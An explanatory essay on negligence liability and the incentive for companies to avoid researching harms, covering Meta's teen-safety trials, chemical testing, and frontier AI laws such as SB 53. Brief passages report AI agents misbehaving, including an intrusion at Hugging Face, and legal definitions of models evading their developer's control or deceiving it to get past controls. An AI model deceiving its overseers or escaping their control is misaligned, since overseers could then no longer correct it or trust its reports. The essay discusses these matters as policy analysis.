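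Other research looked at how people's emotional wellbeing changed with their use of Facebook. This seems to include Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment that became public in November 2025 through court filings in related cases. According to those filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. An experiment is more useful to a plaintiff than a survey because it suggests that the product causes the harm, whereas a survey might find a link only because unhappy teenagers use Instagram more.

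A third group of documents concerned particular features and rules. Inside Telecom's *Meta in Court Again. Is It the End of Its Digital Immunity?*, also relying on CNBC, says that researchers at both companies had long warned about infinite scroll and beauty filters, and that one internal policy let an account collect 16 reports of predatory behaviour before a ban. Warnings about a feature support a claim that the company should have changed it. The 16-report rule is evidence of breach because it records a decision about how much danger to tolerate, rather than a research finding.

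Kaley signed up for Instagram at nine, which must have been around 2015. Research from 2020 or 2021 can therefore show what Meta knew during her later teens, when it could still have changed the app or warned her, but not what it knew when she joined.

Jurors don't publish their reasons, so outsiders can't know which internal document mattered most. Lexi Hazam, a lawyer for other plaintiffs, told Bloomberg that the verdicts showed "how powerful that evidence is" (Bloomberg Government, *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*, 2026). She had good reason to say so because she had a trial coming up. But the 10–2 vote on what the companies knew would be hard to explain if the internal records hadn't influenced the jurors.

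### From the researcher to the jury

Suppose a company's researcher surveys teenagers and emails the results to a manager. If somebody later sues, the company's lawyers will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case before discovery, and if they succeed, the plaintiff never sees the email. For years, online platforms could often get cases dismissed this early under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from liability for what their users post. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes how the plaintiffs in both Meta cases reached discovery by attacking the company's designs and its own conduct instead of its users' posts, and concludes that "discovery is where the cases were won".

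In discovery, the plaintiff's lawyers ask for everything the company has on, say, teenagers' wellbeing. Attorney–client privilege lets the company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. A survey of users isn't legal advice, even if the company copies a lawyer into the email. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use the privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit or block findings about harm to teenagers. Meta disagreed and described the discussions as routine.

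The plaintiff's lawyers then question the researcher and the managers under oath about who read the results and what they did next. At trial, the rule against hearsay excludes many statements made outside court, but it generally lets a plaintiff use what the defendant's employees wrote about their own work. The judge can still exclude a document that would unfairly prejudice the jury. If the judge admits it, a witness explains it to the jurors, who can use it to decide several questions.

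| Question for the jury | What the survey helps to prove | What the plaintiff still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm foreseeable? | The company had reason to expect this kind of injury | A close match between the harm surveyed and the injury |
| Was there a breach? | The danger was large enough to require precautions | A precaution that the company could have afforded |
| Did the product injure this plaintiff? | Many users report the same harm | Evidence about the plaintiff's own life |
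| Should there be punitive damages? | Somebody knew of the danger | Strong evidence that a senior manager knew and carried on regardless |

Meta concentrated on the third question in Los Angeles, arguing that Kaley's difficulties at home and school had begun before she used Instagram. A study of average users can't be used to rebut that argument. On the first two questions, a plaintiff could rely on outside research instead of the company's own, as in *Borel*. Punitive damages are harder to win that way, because in California they normally require proof that the company knew of the danger. A company that avoids research therefore protects itself mainly against punitive damages, which made up half of the Los Angeles award.

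### The appeals and the settlement with the states

The Los Angeles trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused both companies a new trial in June 2026, and both gave notice of appeal in July. Neither appeal seems to have produced a ruling by early December. In the Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen expected the companies to rely on Section 230 and perhaps to argue that the judge wrongly admitted evidence. If they win on Section 230, similar suits may again end before the companies have to disclose their internal research.

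In New Mexico, the case continued before a judge without a jury. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'* (Gil, 2026) reports that he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to remedy the harm, bringing the total to $942 million. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025 (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026), so the judgments cost it about six days' profit.

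A coalition of state attorneys general took Meta to trial on 18 August in a much larger case. Arturo Béjar, a former employee, testified that he had seen several internal surveys of users, including teenagers, about harmful content and negative feelings on the platforms. According to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he said the company had almost always put growth in users and revenue ahead of safety.

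The two sides settled eight days after the trial began. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, while News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a lower maximum. According to Meta, about 30% of the money is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay matching amounts. Meta also agreed to default time limits for teenagers and other changes to its apps. The judge had approved the deal by 27 August.

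In the settlement, Meta promised to regularly evaluate how often teenagers are exposed to potentially harmful experiences. These evaluations could become evidence in later suits, much as the earlier surveys did, but Meta can no longer avoid that risk by not doing the research.

In October, in a separate case, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and content moderation. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction on appeal. Neither that sum nor the settlement measures what Meta's research on teenagers cost it in negligence liability.

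### The effect of one written warning

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that a single documented warning can make a company much more careful. If an employee reports a danger by email and the danger later injures someone, the plaintiff can obtain the email and use it to prove that the company knew. Managers can foresee this when they read the email. Casper therefore advised people at companies doing risky work to raise dangers in writing.

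Suppose a company has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million injury. Its lawyers think a victim would win 20% of the time if no internal email had warned of the risk, and 60% of the time if one had. Such an email raises the company's expected damages from $200,000 to $600,000, so a $400,000 precaution that would prevent the injury now saves the company money.

The company would save even more if nobody wrote the email. It would then face $200,000 in expected damages and skip the precaution, leaving the public with an expected loss of $1 million. Casper likewise says that companies train their staff in "safe communication" to keep them from creating damaging documents.

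Several people who replied to Casper thought he had underestimated the downsides of written warnings. An engineer who works on trains said somebody had pointed out in an email that drivers could sound the horn more quietly than the regulations required. The company didn't want to argue about the email in court, so new trains now have louder horns, which the engineer said disturb everyone near the line and save no lives. A weak warning can therefore lead a company to take a precaution that the Hand formula would not require. In the example above, if the true chance of injury were 0.2%, the precaution would cost four times the loss it prevented.

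Another objection was that companies have good reason to discourage speculative emails. Even a harmless remark can be expensive to explain in court, and a plaintiff's lawyer may use it to extract a settlement. A long list of imagined dangers can also hide the real ones. These are good reasons to ask engineers to send concerns to someone who will investigate them, but not to keep the concerns out of the records.

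The longest argument was about whether the email is necessary, since the engineer could testify to having warned the boss. One reader thought a company would be foolish to dispute that testimony when its own policy had prevented any record. Others expected several managers to say they remembered no such conversation. Written evidence is safer for the engineer, but it isn't conclusive either, because the company may show that it asked other engineers and reasonably believed them.

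Google had let employees' chats delete automatically after 24 hours. In a suit brought by the games company Epic, a federal judge told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and Google lost. Companies may usually delete old records under an ordinary policy, but they have to stop once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Never creating the record is safer for them, so Casper's problem is hard to solve by punishing deletion.

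Meta's history suggests that written warnings put less pressure on companies than Casper hoped. Meta had many of them, and Béjar testified that safety changes were still difficult to make. This may be because Meta expected Section 230 to keep such documents away from juries. AI developers have less reason to rely on that protection, since a chatbot's replies are not obviously someone else's posts. Written warnings may therefore worry them more.

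### Whether companies now study harm less

The most direct evidence that companies cut back on internal research comes from Meta's own researchers. Sattizahn (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that the company changed its rules after Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave Congress internal findings about teenagers in 2021. He testified that managers told researchers how to write reports to limit the risk to Meta, and restricted access to internal groups where teams had shared data. Savage (2025) wrote in answers to the senators that Meta's lawyers had blocked some research and edited other research afterwards to obscure its findings.

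The new rules covered research on "sensitive" topics, including children and harassment, according to *Former Meta researchers*, a news report based on documents obtained by the Washington Post. The rules advised researchers to avoid terms such as "illegal". Six current and former employees supported the disclosures with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Meta called the account a "predetermined and false narrative" and said there was nothing controversial about lawyers advising research teams.

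This is fairly strong evidence that Meta restricted research, but it doesn't show that liability was the reason. The restrictions began more than four years before the March verdicts, so the verdicts can't have caused them. The company may have feared lawsuits in 2021, but Haugen's disclosures had also brought bad publicity and a congressional inquiry. A rule against writing "illegal" looks like it came from lawyers, but a company would also lock down internal groups to prevent another leak.

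George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified in the states' trial that the company's wellbeing team existed partly to protect it from lawsuits (Daily Journal, *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits*, 2026). If he is right, fear of liability led Meta both to control what researchers wrote and to employ people to work on wellbeing. He also said that managers often sidelined safety features that threatened to reduce how much people used the apps. This leaves a company exposed, because it has paid for evidence of a danger that it did not remove.

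There is concern that AI developers will suppress research into how their products affect users, but little evidence that they have. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, reported for CNBC that OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in such research and now had to ask whether to continue or suppress it. The report describes an incentive to suppress the work but no decision by either company to do so. Researchers quoted in the report also feared that AI companies study model behaviour more than effects on people, especially children. This imbalance would be consistent with a company trying to avoid liability, but it could equally arise because most of the staff are machine-learning researchers.

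WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One had complained of growing pressure to advocate for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. Even if the report is accurate, fear of negligence liability probably doesn't explain the reluctance, because workers who lose their jobs to AI generally can't sue the developer for it. Concern about politics or the company's reputation would be a more likely reason to hold back those findings.

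There is also evidence that a company facing serious lawsuits may still release findings that plaintiffs can use. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning in October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued it. By mid-October 2026 it had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) found that, in the week of the March verdicts, companies were paying more attention to children's safety, particularly age verification.

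Those publications don't settle the question, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what it chose not to publish or study. Some of the 19 cases, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, had outside victims who might have gone public anyway. The cases also concern what agents did, which a company has to investigate to fix its product, rather than the slower effects of a chatbot on its users. To measure a chilling effect, researchers would need to know how many studies of harm each company started, stopped and published before and after it faced a serious threat of liability. They would also need the same figures from companies that faced no such threat, and companies don't release them.

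OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal tests can also reduce a company's legal exposure. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. No customer can now claim that the release injured them, but if OpenAI had released the model and it had injured someone, a plaintiff's lawyer would have made the test results one of their first document requests.

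## Toxic chemicals and the incentive not to test

Meta's opponents could use research that Meta had paid for. If a company does no research and nobody else has studied its product, as has happened with many chemical makers, an injured person may be unable to prove even that the product can cause the injury. The company's ignorance then protects it against the whole claim, whereas Meta's would have helped mainly against punitive damages.

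### How chemical makers benefit from ignorance

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and blamed this partly on the rules of proof. Someone who develops cancer decades after working with a solvent has to show that the solvent can cause that cancer. This normally takes laboratory or animal studies, and some courts insist on epidemiology, which compares illness in exposed and unexposed people. The government can't do all the missing research itself. By 1987 it had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 substances its agencies had nominated, and each study took about six to eight years.

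No experiment can answer some of these questions. To show with 95% confidence that ordinary doses of a chemical cause cancer in fewer than one in a million animals, researchers would need about six million rodents. Other gaps in the evidence exist only because the maker never ran a basic test. Courts make the plaintiff responsible for filling both kinds of gap. Wagner objects to the missing basic tests, which the maker could have run far more easily than its customers.

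A maker that tests risks giving plaintiffs the evidence they lack. The state-of-the-art defence should reward thorough research, but not every state accepts it, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. A jury may also decide that a good testing programme fell slightly short. When Wagner wrote, regulation also discouraged testing. A maker that reported a worrying result to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could expect demands for more tests, while one that had never tested had nothing to report and could usually escape attention.

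Wagner (2004) later argued that when the stakes are high, companies also invest in discrediting public research that suggests they are causing harm. In *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2023) writes that many corporations, particularly in the biomedical field, have postponed or reduced their legal responsibility by controlling the research.

All this is consistent with the duty to test in *Borel*, because Borel could rely on decades of published research. Without it, that duty would have been little use to him, because he could not have proved that the makers' products had made him ill. Wagner's argument concerns slow harms with many possible causes. She accepts that ignorance protects a company much less if its product injures people immediately or causes a disease with almost no other cause.

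### When liability makes testing worthwhile

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied which liability rules lead people to learn about the dangers they create. According to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads people to acquire the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care. Negligence may or may not do so, depending on the details of the rule, and especially on whether a court can blame a defendant for deciding to stay uninformed.

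Suppose an AI model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $500 million of harm. A fix costs $60 million, and a $5 million test would reveal whether the flaw is there. Without the test, the expected harm is $50 million, so the fix is not worth buying. With the test, the developer spends $5 million and buys the fix one time in ten, for an average total of $11 million. The test therefore saves society $39 million on average.

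Whether it saves the developer anything depends on what the developer would otherwise have to pay.

| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts consider only actual knowledge | $0 | $11 million | Skips the test |
| Negligence, if courts also consider what the developer should have known | $50 million | $11 million | Tests |
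| Strict liability | $50 million | $11 million | Tests |
| Either of the last two rules, if victims of an untested model can prove causation only 15% of the time | $7.5 million | $11 million | Skips the test |

The first three rows fit Shavell's result. In the first row, the developer can only lose by testing, since it would then know about the flaw and have to fix it. In the second row, a court would treat skipping the test as itself a breach, because a careful developer would spend $11 million to avoid a $50 million loss.

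The last row shows the problem Wagner raises when she criticises Shavell for assuming that plaintiffs can get their evidence from somewhere other than the manufacturer. When they can't, the developer skips the test under every rule in the table, and victims bear $42.5 million of the $50 million expected loss. Testing would save the developer money only if victims could prove causation at least 22% of the time.

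Insurance can make ignorance even more attractive. An untested developer in the last row could in principle buy full cover for about $7.5 million. If it tests, it faces a bill of either $5 million or $65 million, and a cautious company may dislike that uncertainty even if the average is no higher. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company with access to insurance may prefer not to know about a risk even if the information is free.

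### Strict liability and the choice of release

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at best. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove what the developer knew or should have known, so the developer would gain less by avoiding that knowledge. But he points out that evidence of blame would still expose the developer to punitive damages and would probably lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both kinds of award, but he thinks the drawbacks would be too great, because ordinary compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to be careful.

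He expects strict liability to worsen the problem of causation. When plaintiffs no longer have to prove carelessness, their case rests almost entirely on evidence that the model caused the harm, so the developer has more to gain from making sure that no such evidence exists. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. If customers can use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do, but if it publishes the weights, criminals can run their own copies, and victims will often be unable to show which model the criminals used.

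In an example with invented figures, misuse would cause $50 million of expected harm if the model stays on the developer's servers and $100 million if the weights are public. Victims could prove causation 80% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $40 million if it keeps the weights and $10 million if it publishes them, so it saves money by choosing the more dangerous option. Under negligence, it expects to pay nothing if it keeps the weights and takes reasonable care, but $10 million if it publishes them and juries consider publication careless.

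The comparison depends on what those juries decide. Open models have real benefits for researchers and small companies, and a jury might find that these justified publication. Negligence would then discourage the dangerous release no more than strict liability does. But Ramakrishnan's example shows that a developer can affect the evidence by how it releases a model, as well as by avoiding research.

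### Whether the problem is worse for AI

Ramakrishnan finds these incentives more worrying in AI than elsewhere for three reasons. Makers of cars, drugs and many other dangerous products also answer to regulators that can demand tests, but he sees no comparable system for AI. A handful of companies employ most of the leading experts and hold most of the information. Finally, some of the worst dangers, such as models that escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, are still poorly understood. He thinks learning more about them may be the most urgent task in governing frontier AI.

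In some ways, though, AI developers have less to gain from ignorance than chemical makers did. Testing whether a chemical causes cancer takes years, but outsiders can test a released model in days or weeks, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. Developers also have to measure how well their models write software, because customers pay for that ability, and it is closely related to the ability to hack. Conversations with a chatbot also leave a written record, which most exposures to a solvent do not.

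Wagner's account fits AI better when the harm comes from a model that a company uses only internally, which outsiders cannot test at all, or when a model slowly harms users' mental health. Depression has many causes, and a company may have changed or withdrawn the model long before an injured user's expert could examine it. In cases like these, the company's own research may be the only good evidence of causation.

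Others think liability mostly encourages testing. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation of safety work reduces a responsible developer's liability. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that such records can significantly reduce a company's exposure and make insurance easier to get.

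That is probably right for a company that would have done the research anyway and intends to act on the results. But the developer in the last row of the table would still save $3.5 million on average by not looking for flaws, even though it would fix any it found and could show a jury excellent records.

### Wilful blindness

Courts have long treated some people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test for this doctrine, called wilful blindness, in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer from one it bought in Hong Kong, which had no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to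 avoid learning of it. It rejected a looser test that required only indifference to a known risk.

*Global-Tech* was a patent case, and state courts don't have to apply its test to injury cases. If they did, the developer in the example would probably not count as willfully blind. A 10% chance of a flaw is not a high probability, and leaving a test undone may not be a deliberate action. The doctrine would better fit a manager who sees alarming early results and orders the team to stop before it can confirm them. That gives companies an awkward incentive not to start the research at all, since starting and then stopping carries more legal risk.

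In negligence cases, a jury can already consider what the defendant should have known, so the doctrine of wilful blindness helps plaintiffs most when they must prove actual knowledge, chiefly to win punitive damages. The doctrine takes no rights away from injured people, but they have to prove what managers believed, which takes long and expensive discovery. It also doesn't help them prove causation.

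Some judges have dealt with causation more directly. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, although a county inspector had notified the owners of safety violations three times. Nobody knew how they had drowned. The Supreme Court of California made the owners prove that their violations had not caused the deaths. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a company running a chemical plant in Missouri had failed to record toxic leaks or to install monitors it had promised the state. The appeals court accepted weak proof of causation from the plaintiffs because the company's conduct had made better proof impossible.

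Ramakrishnan sees these rulings as part of a wider pattern in which judges demand less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. If AI plaintiffs could count on this, their chance of proving causation might rise from 15% to above the 22% at which testing becomes worthwhile for the developer. But the defendants in both cases had broken specific safety rules. A judge would have less reason to relax the standard of proof against a developer that skipped a test no rule required.

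### Extra damages and presumed causation

Legislatures could change the calculation by raising the price of ignorance, and Ramakrishnan outlines four ways to do it:

- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable measures to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically.
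- After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of a company that had not hired such outsiders would be personally liable.
- After a catastrophe, the company and its directors would face similar penalties if they had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm.

In the example, extra damages equal to half the compensation would raise the untested developer's expected liability from $7.5 million to $11.25 million, just enough to make it test. The same rule does little for harms that are very hard to trace. If victims could prove causation only 2% of the time, the developer would expect to pay $1 million in compensation, and the total award would have to be more than 11 times the harm for testing to be the cheaper option. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation, roughly the most that the US Supreme Court normally allows, would bring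 the total to only ten times the harm.

Personal liability is meant to influence managers whose company could not pay for a catastrophe, but insurance may weaken its effect. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors (board members who don't work for the company) had paid damages with their own money. A legislature that wanted directors to worry about losing their own money would have to limit what insurers could cover.

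Extra damages do not reduce injured people's compensation if the money goes to them. If it goes to the government, the penalty could leave less for victims when a company is running out of money. A rule that punished every failure to discover an incident would penalize a developer that searched carefully and missed one, so requiring reasonable measures would be fairer. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough, because a company pays the penalty only if somebody sues it and wins.

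Wagner would address that difficulty by changing who has to prove causation. If a maker had not done a minimum of safety testing, a plaintiff would have to show only exposure to the product and a serious illness that it could plausibly have caused. The maker would then have to prove that its product did not cause the illness. A maker that had done comprehensive tests and found the product safe would be immune from suit, and one that had done only the minimum would face the ordinary rules. Wagner would give the industry five to ten years' notice.

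For the developer in the example, this would raise expected liability from $7.5 million towards $50 million, so the developer would test. The drawback is the immunity, which would leave anyone hurt by a flaw the tests missed without compensation. Suppose the required tests catch four out of five flaws. There is then a 2% chance that a flaw remains, so victims bear an expected $10 million of uncompensated harm. As a group, they are still much better off than in the last row of the table, where they bear $42.5 million.

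The presumption could also make a developer pay for harm it did not cause. This is a serious problem with chatbots, since many ChatGPT users would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect on them. A developer that had not tested its chatbot might owe compensation for nearly all of these deaths unless it could show that other causes explained each one.

*Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) proposed that failing to test a chemical should itself be a public nuisance. A court could then order the maker to do the tests without proof of a physical injury. Such an order might prevent injuries, but it would not compensate anyone already injured.

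### Privileges for safety research

A company might study its products more freely if plaintiffs could not use the results. Legislatures have granted privileges of this kind in medicine and aviation, and the evidence that they work is mixed.

Almost every US state keeps hospitals' peer review of doctors out of malpractice trials. In 2005 Congress added a federal privilege for reports of errors and near misses that hospitals send to specialist safety organisations. Yet in 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the cases in which Medicare patients were harmed, even to their own hospital's reporting system, often because they did not think they had to report that kind of event. Fear of lawsuits was evidently not the only obstacle to reporting, and the privilege had not removed the others.

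In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation when care had been poor. New claims per patient visit later fell by about a third. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but it does not seem to have led to many more lawsuits.

Aviation has had more success. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. In return, the aviation regulator waives penalties for many accidental violations. The programme receives tens of thousands of reports a year. But pilots mainly gain protection from the regulator, and the programme does not cover accidents or crimes, so injured people lose little because of it. A separate federal law keeps the official accident board's conclusions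 out of damages trials, although plaintiffs can use the facts its investigators find.

Makers of aircraft software, by contrast, have to document their work throughout the software's life, and regulators can audit the records. Kierans and colleagues argue that this openness has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability, though they offer no figures to support the claim.

A privilege would not persuade the developer in the example to test. Testing and fixing any flaw costs it $11 million on average, while not testing costs $7.5 million, and keeping the results secret changes neither figure. A privilege helps only if the developer wants the results for some other reason, such as improving its product, but doesn't test because it fears that plaintiffs will use them.

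A privilege for test results could also stop injured people from proving their case. If courts considered only actual knowledge and the test results were secret, a developer could find a flaw, leave it in and pay nothing. A broad privilege would have kept Meta's surveys of teenagers from the jurors in New Mexico and Los Angeles. A narrower privilege would do less damage. It could protect the opinions of staff who review an incident but not test results, or apply only if the company gave the results to a regulator and acted on them.

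### Mandatory testing

The best evidence for simply requiring tests comes from figures Wagner took from a 1984 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The figures show how often there was enough research to assess, at least partly, a substance's danger to health.

| Type of substance | Share with enough research for a partial assessment |
|---|---|
| Food additives | 95% |
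| Pesticides | 94% |
| Drugs | 92% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 62% |
| Largely unregulated chemicals | About 10% |

The figures are old, and Congress strengthened the law on industrial chemicals in 2016. Companies may also have had other reasons to study drugs and pesticides, which are meant to affect living things. But the makers of all these products faced much the same rules of proof in court, so a difference this large is hard to explain without the testing requirements.

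The power to require tests achieves little if an agency rarely uses it. By 1989 the EPA had received complete test data for only six industrial chemicals under its programme for ordering tests. Companies can also meet formal requirements while avoiding difficult questions. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

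Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their risks, and that independent people must have the power to check their work. To prevent wilful blindness, Rane would also have regulators require companies to run tests and simulations before an AI system reaches consumers, and to disclose the results.

In the example, a developer required to test would fix the flaw even if victims could still prove causation only 15% of the time. Once it had found the flaw, it would face an expected liability of $75 million (15% of $500 million) for leaving it in, compared with $60 million to fix it. If victims could prove causation less than 12% of the time, the developer would save money by leaving the flaw in, so the law would also have to require the fix or make the developer publish the test results.

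Injured people can lose their claims under a testing law if official approval replaces the right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter had burst inside a patient, and the US Supreme Court held that he could not challenge its design or labelling under state law because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a detailed review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a musician who had lost an arm keep her award against the maker of an approved drug. The outcomes differed mainly because Congress had expressly overridden some state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs. A law that requires AI companies to test their models could likewise give victims better evidence for a lawsuit or take away their right to sue.

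## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

California nearly enacted a testing requirement for AI models in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since rely mainly on disclosure.

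### The duty of care in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance", which opponents described as a guarantee that no use of the model could end in catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* suggests that this misreading helped get the phrase replaced with "reasonable care".

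SB 1047's duty of reasonable care was less novel than the fight over it implied, because negligence law already requires such care. The bill would have changed enforcement more. A negligence suit can't succeed until someone has been hurt, but SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones.

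The duty also began before training. A developer can hardly avoid producing a dangerous model without some idea of what the model will be able to do, so the bill came close to requiring a capability forecast. Courts would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care by considering how its safety protocol compared with its competitors' and how rigorously it had investigated the risks, which would have put a company that avoided investigating at a disadvantage. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to make their models' actions traceable, which would have helped victims show whose model injured them.

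Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. In effect, he wanted better forecasting before the state imposed the duty. His objection to a size threshold was probably not decisive, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

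### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions due care only in the opening findings. There the legislature declares that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This resembles the duty to test in *Borel*, but the findings impose no obligations.

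The law's obligations concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
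- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Most of the injuries people have sued over fall outside this definition. Suicides by separate ChatGPT users don't arise from a single incident. The cold-storage firm's $50 million loss is a twentieth of the property threshold. Because the risk must be foreseeable, a developer has no duty under SB 53 to plan for a catastrophe that nobody could have anticipated. The law doesn't say who must be able to foresee the risk, though a court would probably apply the usual test of what a reasonable developer could foresee.

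Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

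Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

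SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. The developer must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those a report accuses. These reports could matter for punitive damages, which in California depend on what senior people knew, because a director who has received an engineer's warning will find it hard to deny knowing of the danger.

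Only the attorney general can recover the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. Employees can sue over retaliation.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition of catastrophic risk and nearly the same list of framework topics. The main differences are in reporting, audits and penalties.

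| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
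| Private suits for violations | No express bar | Law creates no right to sue | Law creates no right to sue |

New York's bill originally set higher penalties, of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. But it covered a narrower set of harms. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening is foreseeable but not probable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which uses California's definition, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

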